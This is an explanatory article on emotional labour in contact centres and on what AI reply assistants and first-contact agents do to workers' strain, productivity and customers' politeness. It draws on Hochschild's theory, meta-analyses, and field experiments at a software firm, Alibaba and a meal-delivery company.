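# What automating emotionally demanding service work does to workers and customers

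## Emotional labour and the work of a contact centre

Emotional labour is managing one's feelings, and how they show, as part of a paid job and under the employer's rules. The American sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term in the early 1980s, after watching an airline teach its cabin crew to smile. Contact centres, which answer a company's customers by phone, chat or email, depend heavily on emotional labour because their workers have to be patient with customers as well as inform them. Companies now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Some give workers software that suggests what to write, some have software answer first, and a few have replaced the workers altogether. The effect on workers, customers and firms depends a good deal on which part of the job is automated.

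This call is invented but ordinary. A woman rings her broadband provider because it has charged her for the third month running for a router she sent back. She has waited twenty-five minutes and has already told the story to two other people. The worker who picks up hears shouting before he has finished giving his name. He feels a jolt of anger or alarm but must hide it, because his employer expects him to sound calm and sorry. While she talks, he searches her account and finds no record of a return, so he opens the warehouse's list, where someone has mistyped the serial number. Meanwhile she has called him useless. He deliberately slows his voice and apologises for a mistake he did not make, while trying to keep the serial number in his head. The refund is £45, but he can approve only £30 himself, so he puts her on hold and looks for a manager, which to her sounds like another brush-off.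 Eventually she gets her money and hangs up without thanks. The provider texts her a request to rate him out of ten, and he has about a minute to write his notes before the next call.

In *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*, a review of three decades of research, Grandey and Gabriel (2015) describe an experiment that Gabriel ran in 2013. Participants handled a simulated service call from someone working with the researchers who, for some of them, grew steadily ruder. They then listened to the recording and continuously rated what they had felt and how hard they had worked to manage it. Rudeness lowered their mood at once. Their faking rose sharply with the rudeness, and their efforts to feel differently rose more slowly. The ratings come from only nineteen people, who judged themselves after the call, so they give only a rough picture of the process.

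### Hochschild's account

Hochschild (1983), in *The Managed Heart*, drew her examples mainly from flight attendants, whom she observed in training at Delta Airlines, and from bill collectors. A flight attendant has to make a passenger feel welcome, and a collector has to make a debtor feel alarmed or ashamed. Both do emotional labour by her definition. A job qualifies if it involves face-to-face or voice-to-voice contact with the public, if the worker has to produce an emotional state in someone else, and if the employer has some control, through training and supervision, over the worker's emotional activity. Doctors and lawyers usually meet only the first two conditions, because they have no supervisor on hand to oversee their emotional activity. A contact-centre worker on the phone meets all three, and the employer has considerable control because it can record every word.

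Hochschild uses the term "feeling rules" for shared ideas about what a person ought to feel in a given situation, and how strongly. People mostly notice these rules when they break them, as when a mourner feels relieved or a bride feels miserable. In private life people negotiate the rules with each other, but at work the employer writes them down and they become unequal. A passenger's fare in effect includes the right to be angry with a flight attendant, who has given up her own right to anger in return for a wage. Delta's vocabulary helped to maintain this inequality. Supervisors spoke of an "uncontrolled passenger", never an obnoxious one, and the phrase "mishandled passenger" placed the fault with some unspecified person up the line, which left the attendant with no one to blame and less to be angry about.

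Workers meet the rules in two ways. In surface acting they show the required emotion without feeling it. In deep acting they try to feel it, so that the display is sincere. Hochschild borrowed the idea of deep acting from the Russian theatre director Constantin Stanislavski, who told his actors to summon real feeling through memory and imagination. One flight attendant told her class that when a drunken passenger yelled at her, she kept from getting mad by thinking of him as frightened of flying, and so like a child. Another took deep breaths and relaxed her neck. A third pretended to be "really up" and found that passengers' friendly responses sometimes made her feel that way, which suggests that the two kinds of acting are harder to separate in practice than the definitions imply.

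Hochschild described several ways of approaching the job, each with its own risk. Workers who identify with it completely may burn out and go numb. Those who keep themselves apart from the role may come to despise themselves as insincere or grow cynical about the performance. She thought a lack of control over the work made all of these risks worse. The clearest example was a speed-up, when the airline still expected the same warmth from workers but gave them less time to provide it. This part of her argument applies almost unchanged to contact centres.

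### What the acting costs

In 2000 the psychologist Alicia Grandey connected Hochschild's two kinds of acting to James Gross's 1998 theory of emotion regulation. In Gross's theory, an emotion develops in steps: something happens, the person attends to it and interprets it, a feeling forms, and the voice and face respond. Deep acting intervenes early, by redirecting attention or reinterpreting the event. Surface acting comes late, so an angry worker stays angry and has to keep controlling his voice for as long as the anger lasts. Gross's early methods also include changing or avoiding the situation, but contact-centre workers have little scope to do either. *AI on My Shoulder* (Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes their jobs as often low-paid, with too little discretion to respond to mistreatment. The worker on the router call cannot choose another customer or change the refund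 limit.

Most of the evidence on harm to workers comes from questionnaires. Hülsheger and Schewe (2011), in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, pooled 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Surface acting, and the felt gap between a worker's emotions and the job's rules, had correlations of between 0.39 and 0.48 with exhaustion and other signs of impaired well-being. Their correlations with job satisfaction and similar attitudes were between −0.24 and −0.40, and with performance between −0.05 and −0.20. Deep acting was only weakly related to well-being and attitudes, but it went with better emotional performance (0.18) and more satisfied customers (0.37). These figures are substantial for this kind of research, but the well-being correlations, when squared, correspond to only about 15 to 23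 per cent of the variation between workers.

Later reviews have found the same pattern. *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023) combined 545 correlations from 175 studies and concluded that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers, depending on which kind of acting they use. A 2025 meta-analysis by Zhao, Gao and Gao linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link for deep acting, according to a summary in *Persona-mediated dissociation*, an article on sex workers.

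None of this establishes that faking causes exhaustion. A tired worker may have no energy left for anything except faking, or a bad run of callers could produce both. People with gloomy temperaments report more surface acting and more strain, and Grandey and Gabriel complain that some of the standard questions about surface acting partly measure bad mood, so some of the correlation comes from the wording. The link is harder to dismiss because it survives when researchers allow for negative personality or measure the acting first and the strain later. Studies that question the same workers repeatedly over their working days also help, because they compare each person with herself. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment*, a review of such studies, describes two on job satisfaction. Surface acting lowered it in both, while deep acting made no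 difference in one and lowered it in the other. Deep acting is probably less harmful to workers than surface acting, but it would be rash to assume it does no harm.

The evidence also conflicts on what works on the listener. In laboratory experiments, people who suppress an expression change their visible display more effectively than people who reinterpret the situation, which is a form of deep acting. In workplaces, however, deep acting is associated with the better display. Grandey and Gabriel again suspect the questionnaires, because the deep-acting items also reflect how much a worker cares about the job. If they are right, telling an unmotivated worker to act more deeply may achieve little.

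There is experimental evidence that customers' verbal aggression impairs workers' thinking. In *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs*, Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues (2012) ran four experiments in which they varied how customers spoke. Participants who faced verbal aggression remembered less of what the customer had asked for. Employees of a mobile phone company did worse on tests of recognition and of working memory, the capacity to hold something in mind while using it. In another experiment, the ability to take another person's perspective reduced the effect. In the last, aggression lowered the quality of participants' work, most of all when the customer had high status. So on the router call, the customer's shouting makes it harder for the worker to remember the serial number. The angrier the customer is, the lower her chances of a quick solution, even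 though the worker has not chosen to help her less.

Some workers respond to customers' behaviour with incivility of their own, which probably worsens the service. *Sticks and Stones Can Break my Bones* (Walker, van Jaarsveld and Skarlicki, 2017) uses call transcripts to examine what customers do to provoke this. Rellie Derfler-Rozin, one of Rafaeli's co-authors, concluded in a summary from the University of Maryland (2012) that managers should let employees end calls from abusive customers. Few measures would do more to restore the missing option in Gross's list. South Korea has since legislated to protect such workers.

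### What the work gives back

Several of Hochschild's critics would object to inferring from the correlations that any machine able to take over emotional labour would benefit workers. Sharon Bolton and Carol Boyd, who studied airline cabin crew in 2003, argued that she had failed to separate the quite different reasons workers have for managing their feelings. Crew do it because the company pays them to, but also out of professional pride, and sometimes as a gift to a passenger or colleague that no manager asked for. Bolton and Boyd saw workers as skilled managers of emotion who keep some say over when to give of themselves and when to go through the motions.

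Hochschild called emotional labour "potentially good" and described the civility it makes possible between strangers as a remarkable achievement. She objected to who controls the work and who profits from it. She and Bolton differ mainly over how much control workers have in practice, and a contact centre with scripts and recorded calls fits Hochschild's account better than the work of a cabin crew does.

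The evidence on motives does partly support the critics. Grandey and Gabriel report a study by von Gilsa and colleagues (2014) that tracked workers' reasons for managing their feelings from day to day. Workers did more deep acting and showed more genuine emotion when they managed their feelings for pleasure, to improve their own mood or a relationship, and did more surface acting when they wanted to avoid an argument or meet a requirement. Workers who feel obliged to hide negative emotions also report more burnout and less satisfaction, while an obligation to show positive emotions has no clear link to strain and a weak positive link to satisfaction. People in occupations that experts rate as emotionally demanding report higher burnout in one study and higher job satisfaction in another, so working in such an occupation does not reliably harm people.

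The effect on workers therefore depends largely on which contacts are automated. Fewer abusive callers would spare them the demand that causes most of the measured harm, but fewer grateful callers would remove a reward whose value researchers understand far less well. Grandey and Gabriel note that almost nobody has studied customers' kindness to employees, although the few results suggest that some of it improves mood and reduces stress. On pay, they cite research by Glomb and colleagues in which more emotionally demanding jobs paid lower wages, unless the jobs were also intellectually demanding.

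### How a contact centre runs

A contact begins with routing, in which software uses the number the customer dialled, the menu option she chose, her account and sometimes her language to place her in a queue for workers with the matching skills. Routing also affects which emotions each worker faces, though nobody designs it for that purpose. Workers on the cancellations line spend their day with customers who are fed up, while those who set up new accounts mostly hear from people who want something and expect to get it.

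Managers watch handling time, the time a worker spends on one contact including the notes afterwards, because it determines how many workers they need. If 300 calls arrive in an hour and each takes six minutes, the centre has thirty hours of work to do in that hour and needs at least thirty people. In practice it needs more, because calls arrive in bunches. Cutting half a minute from each call lowers the minimum to 27.5. The saving is considerable in a large operation, so managers press workers to shorten calls. This pressure is the contact-centre form of Hochschild's speed-up, and the half-minute it removes may be the time a worker would have spent letting the customer finish her sentence.

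A call can be short without solving the customer's problem, so many centres also count repeat contacts, where a customer comes back about the same problem within a set number of days. This corrects for workers who hurry people off the line, but it doesn't distinguish customers whose problem was solved from those who gave up or left for a competitor.

Customer ratings capture some of what call times miss. But they come only from customers who respond, and those customers often judge the worker for something the company did. The woman with the router may give him two out of ten because of something the warehouse did. Ratings also help to supervise workers, as passengers' letters did at Delta when Hochschild studied the airline. Letters of complaint and praise, which staff called "onion" and "orchid" letters, went into personnel files. Supervisors rarely needed to stand over attendants, who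 treated each passenger as someone who might write one.

Escalation means passing a conversation from a worker to a manager or, where software answers first, from the software to a worker. Firms prefer a low escalation rate because escalated contacts cost more. A low rate can mean that the first line solves most problems or that customers cannot find a way past it, and a manager cannot tell which from the rate alone.

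Das Swain and colleagues describe front-line service as notorious for low satisfaction and high staff turnover, and they connect both to rude clients. Each departure costs the firm recruitment and training, and it leaves more calls to new staff who do not yet know how the firm works. Turnover also distorts research. Hochschild observed that bill collectors who disliked the work soon quit, so a survey of current staff will make the job look more bearable than it is for the average person who tries it.

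Much of this work has moved from voice to text, which changes how workers perform emotion. *Digital emotional labor* (2026) draws on observations of service centres and interviews with workers and their managers. Emotions were milder in chat. Workers could use prewritten messages and revise a reply before sending it, so expressing sympathy took more thought and less feeling. It was also less effective, because customers found the replies robotic. Some workers also had to convince customers that they were human. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but customers' familiarity with chatbots creates this extra work even for workers who use no AI.

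### Three uses of AI

An AI assistant may find the customer's records, summarise what she told the last two people, or draft the apology, but the worker decides what to send. On the router call, it might have matched the mistyped serial number in seconds, just when the shouting was most impairing the worker's memory. It could also help with the feelings themselves. Das Swain and colleagues built an assistant called Care-Pilot on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It reads a rude exchange and offers the worker a calmer way to look at it, in effect prompting deep acting. In a comparison covering 665 support messages, 143 service workers judged the software's messages more sincere and more actionable than those human colleagues had written. Twenty workers then tried it with simulated clients and said it helped them steer away from negative thoughts and see the client as a person, though they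 missed the shared experience a colleague brings. The study involved no real customers, so it does not show whether such a tool reduces exhaustion over months of work. Hochschild thought that the more tips workers receive from above about how to see and feel, the less control they have over their own acting. Her concern would also apply to tips from an employer's software.

An AI agent that takes the first contact changes the job differently. It deals with the customer by chat or voice, may carry out steps such as a refund, and passes on what it cannot settle. Workers handle fewer contacts, but the calls that remain may well be harder on average than before. When a customer has already tried and failed to get help from the software, the worker has to deal with the effects of that failure as well as the original problem. Handling time can therefore rise even if everyone works as well as before.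 An evaluation based only on the AI agent's own conversations will miss most of these effects.

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, emotional labour in Hochschild's sense ends, because nobody is managing their feelings for a wage. The customer is still angry or distressed, and the firm still wants them to calm down. Hochschild wrote in 1983 that emotional labour might either spread as automation eliminated unskilled jobs or decline "as machines replace the personal delivery of services".

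In practice the uses overlap. A company can have an AI agent answer customers first and give an AI assistant to each worker who handles the remaining contacts. If the agent resolves enough contacts, the company has a reason to cut staff. Each use still requires different evidence. To study an assistant, researchers can compare similar workers with and without it. To study an agent that answers first, they have to follow customers through the handover and track what happens to the workers who take over. Replacement is the hardest to study because the workers with the most to report about their well-being have left and no longer receive the company's staff survey.

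## An AI assistant for support workers at a software company

The best-known study of an AI assistant in a contact centre, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), follows 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells software to small businesses. The company gave them an assistant that suggested replies. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent, and customers became politer. The company began introducing the assistant in late 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the system was much weaker than those companies can buy now.

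Earlier workplace software could find a customer's account but did little to help workers respond to the customer's feelings. In KUNC's radio report *How will generative AI such as ChatGPT affect the workplace* (2023), Danielle Li said she thought the new tools could capture some of the human skill this takes.

### How the assistant worked

The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. The journalist Jon Keegan reports in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case* that its developers trained it on successful conversations by the company's top performers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a draft paper that Danielle Li co-wrote, describes how developers usually do this. The client firm provides transcripts labelled with measures such as call length, and often with a marker for the work of recognised top performers. Further training on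 these examples makes the model more likely to reply as a strong worker would have at the same point in a conversation.

Much of what makes someone good at support is hard to put in a manual. A skilled worker may always ask which version of a program the customer is running before suggesting a fix, without thinking of this as a rule. The model can learn the habit from thousands of chats even though nobody has written it down.

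During a chat, the worker saw suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Some suggestions concerned wording, which Axios' *First study to look at AI in the workplace* (2023) describes as key to keeping customers from growing hostile. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions. Li told a seminar that they followed only about 38 per cent of them on average, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI and Worker Productivity*. The software might offer nothing on topics with too few past examples.

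### Measuring the effect

The company gave the assistant to some workers earlier than others, and the researchers used these staggered dates to measure its effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one team gets it in November and another in February. By January the first team has gone from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5. Some of that rise may have other causes, because the workers have two more months of experience and the product may have fewer faults. Over the same period the second team, still without the assistant, has gone from 2.0 to 2.2. Subtracting its rise from the first team's leaves 0.3 problems an hour, or 15 per cent, as the estimated effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and they can repeat the comparison each time another group gets the assistant.

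Workers still waiting for the assistant are the best comparison group, because those who got it earlier may still be improving with it. Comparing workers who just got it with that earlier group would make the effect look too small. The method also assumes that the first team would have improved by the same 0.2 without the assistant, which nobody can check directly. If managers had started with teams that were already improving faster than the others, the estimate would be too high. Random assignment avoids this problem, and Alibaba later used it to test a similar tool.

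### Who became more productive

Most of the 15 per cent gain came from speed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a summary of the published article, reports that workers finished chats faster and handled more of them per hour, while the share of problems they solved rose slightly.

Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most, solving 30 per cent more problems per hour. Workers with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months who did not. The most skilled and experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. The software was trained largely on the work of people like them, so they had little to learn from it. Even so, they followed its suggestions more over time.

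Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gains were largest on moderately rare problems. Workers already know how to deal with the common ones, and the software has too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

Outages helped show whether workers had learned something or were only passing on the assistant's answers. When the assistant stopped giving suggestions, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived. They improved most if they had used it most and followed it most closely. Some of the improvement could come from ordinary experience, and people who follow advice closely may be quick learners anyway, but copying and pasting alone would not easily explain it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones, and the English of workers outside the United States became more fluent. However, sending the assistant's suggestions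 could make their English look more fluent even if they had learned nothing.

### Politer customers

The chats included regular swearing and abuse, and "yelling" in capital letters, according to the researchers, whom Keegan quotes. The tone of customers' messages improved significantly once workers had the assistant. It improved for workers at every level of skill and experience, and most for those in the lower to lower-middle range. Li told the MIT seminar that customers swore less and that newer workers got yelled at less often.

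Customers also became less likely to ask for a manager. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat such a request as a sign that the customer doubts the worker's competence, so the fall suggests that customers had more confidence in the workers. It also means workers less often heard, in effect, that they were no use.

Customers probably weren't responding to a more cheerful manner. Workers already wrote in a peppy tone before the assistant arrived, and the team found little evidence that more positive language made customers happier, according to *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Erik Brynjolfsson's explanation in the article is that people like it when someone solves their problem. If he is right, the assistant improved customers' moods mainly by making workers more competent, and the company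 still required them to sound just as cheerful.

Customers can be polite in a chat without being more satisfied afterwards, and the evidence on satisfaction is mixed. SIEPR's article on the 2023 working paper cites both customer surveys and the language of the chats as evidence that customers were happier. But Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the published study found little average change in customer satisfaction. The evidence about what customers typed to workers is firmer, and it matters more for workers' feelings.

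Staff turnover also fell, mainly because newer workers stayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state this result less firmly than the others. They conclude in the published paper that AI assistance "is associated with reductions in turnover", a phrase CFO Dive had already quoted from the working paper. The published abstract mentions politeness and requests for a manager but not turnover.

This caution is justified because a worker can quit only once. Researchers can compare her speed, or how customers treat her, before and after she gets the assistant, but to study quitting they have to compare different workers. If managers gave the assistant first to workers they expected to keep, turnover would look lower among those who had it even if the software had no effect.

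CBS News' *Can AI help customer service reps help customers better?* went further, reporting that the tool had improved retention, presumably by making conversations more pleasant, and quoting Brynjolfsson as saying that workers "seemed" happier. He was more careful with SIEPR, saying that nobody knew for sure why fewer people left and that his explanation was a guess. The researchers could not test that explanation because they did not measure exhaustion or surface acting.

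### Alibaba's randomised test

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested its assistant in January and February 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping platform. For four weeks, 2,895 randomly chosen support workers had the assistant and another 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. They handled problems that a simpler chatbot had failed to settle, such as refunds, exchanges and delivery costs, and usually had two or three chats open at once. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, showed workers a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers could send either with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

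Workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18 per cent of them never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore estimate two effects. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between workers who had the tool, whether or not they used it, and workers who did not have it. A manager needs to know this effect before installing the tool. The effect of use is the difference the suggestions made when workers used them.

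The researchers estimated the effect of using the assistant by dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access brought about. They did not compare users directly with non-users because workers with lower ratings used the assistant more, which would make it appear to have caused their low ratings. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised use from nothing to 22.8 per cent of a worker's chats on an average day. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives an effect of use of about 0.18 points. This method is valid only if having the assistant on screen makes no difference to workers who ignore it, and those who never used it showed no measurable change.

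| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | no measurable change | no measurable change |

Strikingly, repeat contacts did not fall, even though 38 per cent of chats led to one. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules had not changed. Workers could identify a problem sooner and explain it better, but they had no more power to fix it. Likewise, an assistant could not have raised the refund limit for the worker on the router call. Customers still gave higher ratings. Faster and smoother service can evidently please people without solving more of their problems, so a company that judges an assistant by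 ratings alone will overvalue it.

The assistant also led workers to reply faster and send more messages for each one they received, while customers wrote less, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just agreed. The time workers spent typing did not fall measurably.

### Worse service from the best workers

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their pre-experiment ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest fifth by 0.28. Among the top performers' customers who left a rating, the share who were dissatisfied rose by 7 percentage points. Repeat contacts rose by just under 1 percentage point. The best workers at the software company also became slightly worse, but the loss at Alibaba looks more serious.

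The paper's tentative explanation is that the assistant disrupted these workers' attention. For example, a worker with three chats open might get through the start of one quickly with the software's help, then turn to another customer while the first waits. When the worker comes back, she has to work out where the conversation had got to. The assistant increased the time that top performers spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27 per cent and slowed their replies by 9 per cent. The delays came in the later stages of chats, after the assistant had done its part, and the extra repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes of the end of the chat.

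These percentages are for a worker who uses a suggestion in every chat. Top performers used one in only 18 per cent of their chats, so their time away actually increased by less than 5 per cent, and the estimate behind that figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers looked for other explanations but found little sign that top performers received worse suggestions, relied on them more, took longer to decide about them or had more chats open than comparable workers without the tool.

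Luck may account for part of the gap between the best and worst workers. Four weeks of ratings will put some people in the top fifth because they got easy customers, and others in the bottom fifth because they got difficult ones. Over the next four weeks their luck evens out, so the top group's ratings fall and the bottom group's rise, even if nothing else has changed. Comparing top performers who had the assistant with top performers who did not would remove this effect. But the regressions that Ni and colleagues report adjust for each worker and each day, and do not allow for a separate change in each fifth's ratings between the two periods. The bottom group's estimated gain of 0.81 is almost the same as the raw rise in its ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, as one would expect if the adjustments had removed very little of the effect of luck.

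The evidence on attention has the same weakness. A worker may have earned high ratings partly because few other chats interrupted her that month, and her ratings would also fall back towards normal afterwards. This problem does not affect the average effects in the table, because they do not depend on ranking workers. Some real loss among the best workers is still plausible, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small one at a different company, but it is probably less than 0.28 points.

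### Whether the work became less draining

A polite chat is very likely easier for workers than a rude one, but workers whose customers are politer don't necessarily find the job less draining. Much of the laboratory evidence suggests that they do. Rudeness makes people fake their emotions more, and it impaired participants' memory in experiments by Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which reports a separate Alibaba test of an AI agent, cites earlier research in which customers' negative emotion added to workers' load and could reinforce itself during a chat.

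But the workers also had more chats. If a worker handles 15 per cent more chats an hour, the share that are hostile has to fall by 13 per cent to keep the number of hostile chats in her shift the same. If the share falls by less than that, she has more hostile chats in total, even though her average customer is politer. A faster pace may also take away the pauses she would have used to recover, much as the airlines' speed-up did in Hochschild's account.

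Customers' messages show little about how the worker had to manage her own feelings. She may click to send a sympathetic sentence without feeling any sympathy. That counts as surface acting, but it must take less effort than keeping her voice steady on the phone. Some workers might find this a relief and others might feel more like frauds, but neither research team measured these reactions.

Alibaba's own survey comes a little closer to workers' experience. Five months after the experiment, 834 workers answered it anonymously. About two thirds of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked respondents agreed that the assistant made their work easier. Among the lowest-ranked, 71 per cent agreed that it made them more motivated, compared with 61 per cent of the highest-ranked. Two thirds of all respondents said they tended to follow it at busy times. The answers are encouraging, but the survey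 had no comparison group, and "easier" may only mean less searching for the right answer. A later experiment at a meal-delivery company did ask workers about their mood.

Interviews at a Chinese power company's call centre had more mixed results. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues interviewed thirteen workers whose software transcribed calls and filled in forms. One said he could not do without the transcript, because he could scroll back for an address instead of remembering it. But the software also produced wordy text that workers had to cut and correct, which frustrated them when they were busy. The researchers could not tell whether the workers' psychological burden had risen or fallen overall.

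In one telemarketing experiment, less skilled workers gained the least from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the trial, in which a chatbot handled one stage of the job and forty sales workers handled another. Lower-skilled workers reported stress and lower morale, while higher-skilled workers felt freer and more motivated. At the software company, less skilled workers gained the most, at least in productivity and in how customers treated them. This may be because the company's assistant helped them throughout the conversation, whereas the telemarketing workers had to manage their stage of the sale alone.

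### Who gains from copied skill

The software company got 15 per cent more solved problems from each hour of work. New workers quickly acquired skills that would otherwise have taken months, and the results from the outages suggest that they could take some of these skills to another job. The top performers, whose chats had trained the software, gained little beyond somewhat politer customers. WIRED reporter Caitlin Harrington asked whether the company should compensate them, according to MIT News's summary of her article. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a worker whose chats train a model gives the firm something valuable besides her help to customers, and they suggest that pay could reward it.

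Firms have long copied their best workers' methods. Flight attendants at Delta passed on their tricks for staying calm in training classes, and most scripts probably began as something that worked for one employee. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, accept that the practice is old but argue that software makes the copy much harder to trace or take back. Their example is a support worker who rejects an AI reply and grants a customer in hardship an approved exception. Her correction goes into a log, and a quality team turns it into a model answer. Developers can then use the rejected reply and her better one to tune the assistant, and may build the result into its successor. Anyone can see who wrote the original correction and delete it, but after tuning, it has slightly adjusted a vast set of numbers and nobody can isolate her contribution.

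When she leaves, she keeps her judgment but loses access to the tool, while the firm keeps using what she taught the tool. Ekelhart and colleagues do not conclude that she owns that knowledge, since the employer paid for the work and her coworkers and clients helped form her judgment. They want systems to record who contributed what as it is written, because no later agreement about ownership could be carried out without such records.

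Cullen and colleagues model mathematically how this affects wages. In the model, a firm bargains with its workers in two periods. The firm trains an AI system on records of their work from the first period. In the second, it can use that system if a worker leaves, so it can offer her less to stay. Workers who don't expect this share everything they know and earn less later. If they do expect it, they share less, which lowers output and leaves the firm with a worse AI system.

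Of the workers surveyed, 70 per cent favoured letting each person sell her own data, making it the most popular remedy. In the paper's model, this can leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist. If two workers know the same way of calming a furious customer, the firm needs to buy it only once, so neither can demand a high price, and a sale by one weakens the other's bargaining position. Workers do better in the model if they own the data jointly and bargain as a group. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out conflicts within a union. These could be serious in a contact centre, because novices benefit from the knowledge that experts have most reason to withhold.

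Some experimental evidence suggests that people would withhold their data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a 2026 version of the paper, which reports an experiment with 971 participants from an online survey platform. Half of them watched a video explaining that records of people's work, including their own survey answers, could train AI. In that group, 41 per cent then refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

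Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals carry out simulated tasks from their own fields, such as negotiating a discount or handling a complaint about a manager. They were less willing to let AI systems reuse what they had produced than to let other professionals reuse it. Those who agreed to reuse by AI shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. They worked in fields such as marketing and human resources, so contact-centre workers might choose differently. But contact centres mostly record conversations, and their workers probably have little say over whether AI systems reuse those recordings. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 90 per cent of the American firms that collected data on their workers said that workers could not opt out. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building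 Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, include intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policies they consider.

Firms also have a practical reason to look after the workers whose methods the assistant copies. If the best workers rely on the assistant and stop looking for new solutions, later versions will have less to learn from. This may not matter much while the product stays the same, as it largely did at the software company, but it would matter when customers bring new problems. Brynjolfsson told SIEPR that a smart company would pay and keep its skilled workers so the system could keep learning from them. He and his colleagues had no data on whether this company did so, or whether it used the productivity gain to employ fewer people.

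## AI-suggested replies and workers' mood at a meal-delivery company

In 2021, a US company that delivers prepared meals asked its chat workers from day to day how they felt while it introduced an AI assistant for them. Neither the software company nor Alibaba tracked its workers' moods this way. Those who worked only in chat became happier once they had the assistant, while those who also answered emails or phone calls became less happy. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School ran the experiment with the company. They reported workers' moods in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025) and the effects on customers in a separate article for the journal *Management Science*.

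### An assistant that suggested sympathy

The assistant came from a company founded in 2018 by Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers free mental health support by text message. Zhang and Narayandas call the company L.ai, and its history matches that of Loris, the subject of BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The charity had shared data with Loris, which sold software to customer service departments. After press reports about the arrangement, the charity ended it on 31 January 2022 and asked Loris to delete the data. The charity said Loris had not accessed any of the data since the beginning of 2020. According to Zhang and Narayandas, the assistant was trained on more than 3 million customer service conversations.

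The assistant read the customer's chat messages and suggested a reply or advised the worker on how to respond. Its suggested replies offered help, apologized, validated the customer's feelings, and thanked the customer, in that order. Suppose a customer writes that her meals have arrived a day late and the box is warm. A hurried worker might type, "Please throw them away. What phone number is on your account?" With the assistant, he could instead send, "I'd be glad to help. I'm sorry your meals came late. I know how annoying that is when you were counting on them for dinner. Thank you for telling us." Then he asks for the number. She gets the same refund either way, but the second reply includes sympathy that he may or may not feel. She doesn't know that software wrote it, because the company did not tell customers about the assistant.

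The company switched the assistant on for different chat workers on random dates between 18 January and 29 September 2021, telling each worker privately the day before. The workers were at home and had little chance to discuss it with each other, so few could have changed their behaviour in advance. Email and phone workers did not get the assistant. The developer did not change the software throughout, so all the results describe a system from before ChatGPT.

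### Faster replies and happier customers

The *Management Science* article covers 138 workers and more than 250,000 chats. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the article, reports that workers with the assistant replied 22 per cent faster and sent more messages. Customers' moods also improved. The assistant raised the sentiment score of their last messages by about 0.45 points, on a scale with a maximum of 2, after the researchers allowed for how the customers had sounded at the start.

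The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* repeats the analysis with methods that avoid comparing workers who had just received the assistant with those who already had it. One method gives an improvement of 0.42 points and another only 0.28. The customer's last message is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, since many customers just end with "Thank you". Workers who thank customers more may get more thanks in return, even if customers are no more satisfied.

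As at the software company, newer workers gained the most. The assistant raised customer sentiment by 0.48 points among workers with less than 190 days in the job. The estimate for longer-serving workers was 0.29 points, which could be due to chance. The 70 per cent cut in response time given in the summary is a projection for a hypothetical brand-new worker.

The assistant helped more when customers started in a worse mood, and it worked well for customers who wanted to cancel their subscriptions. One customer wanted to leave because of dietary restrictions, and the assistant prompted the worker to offer a plan with low-fat meals. The company had an interest in keeping the subscriber, but the customer seems to have liked the offer too.

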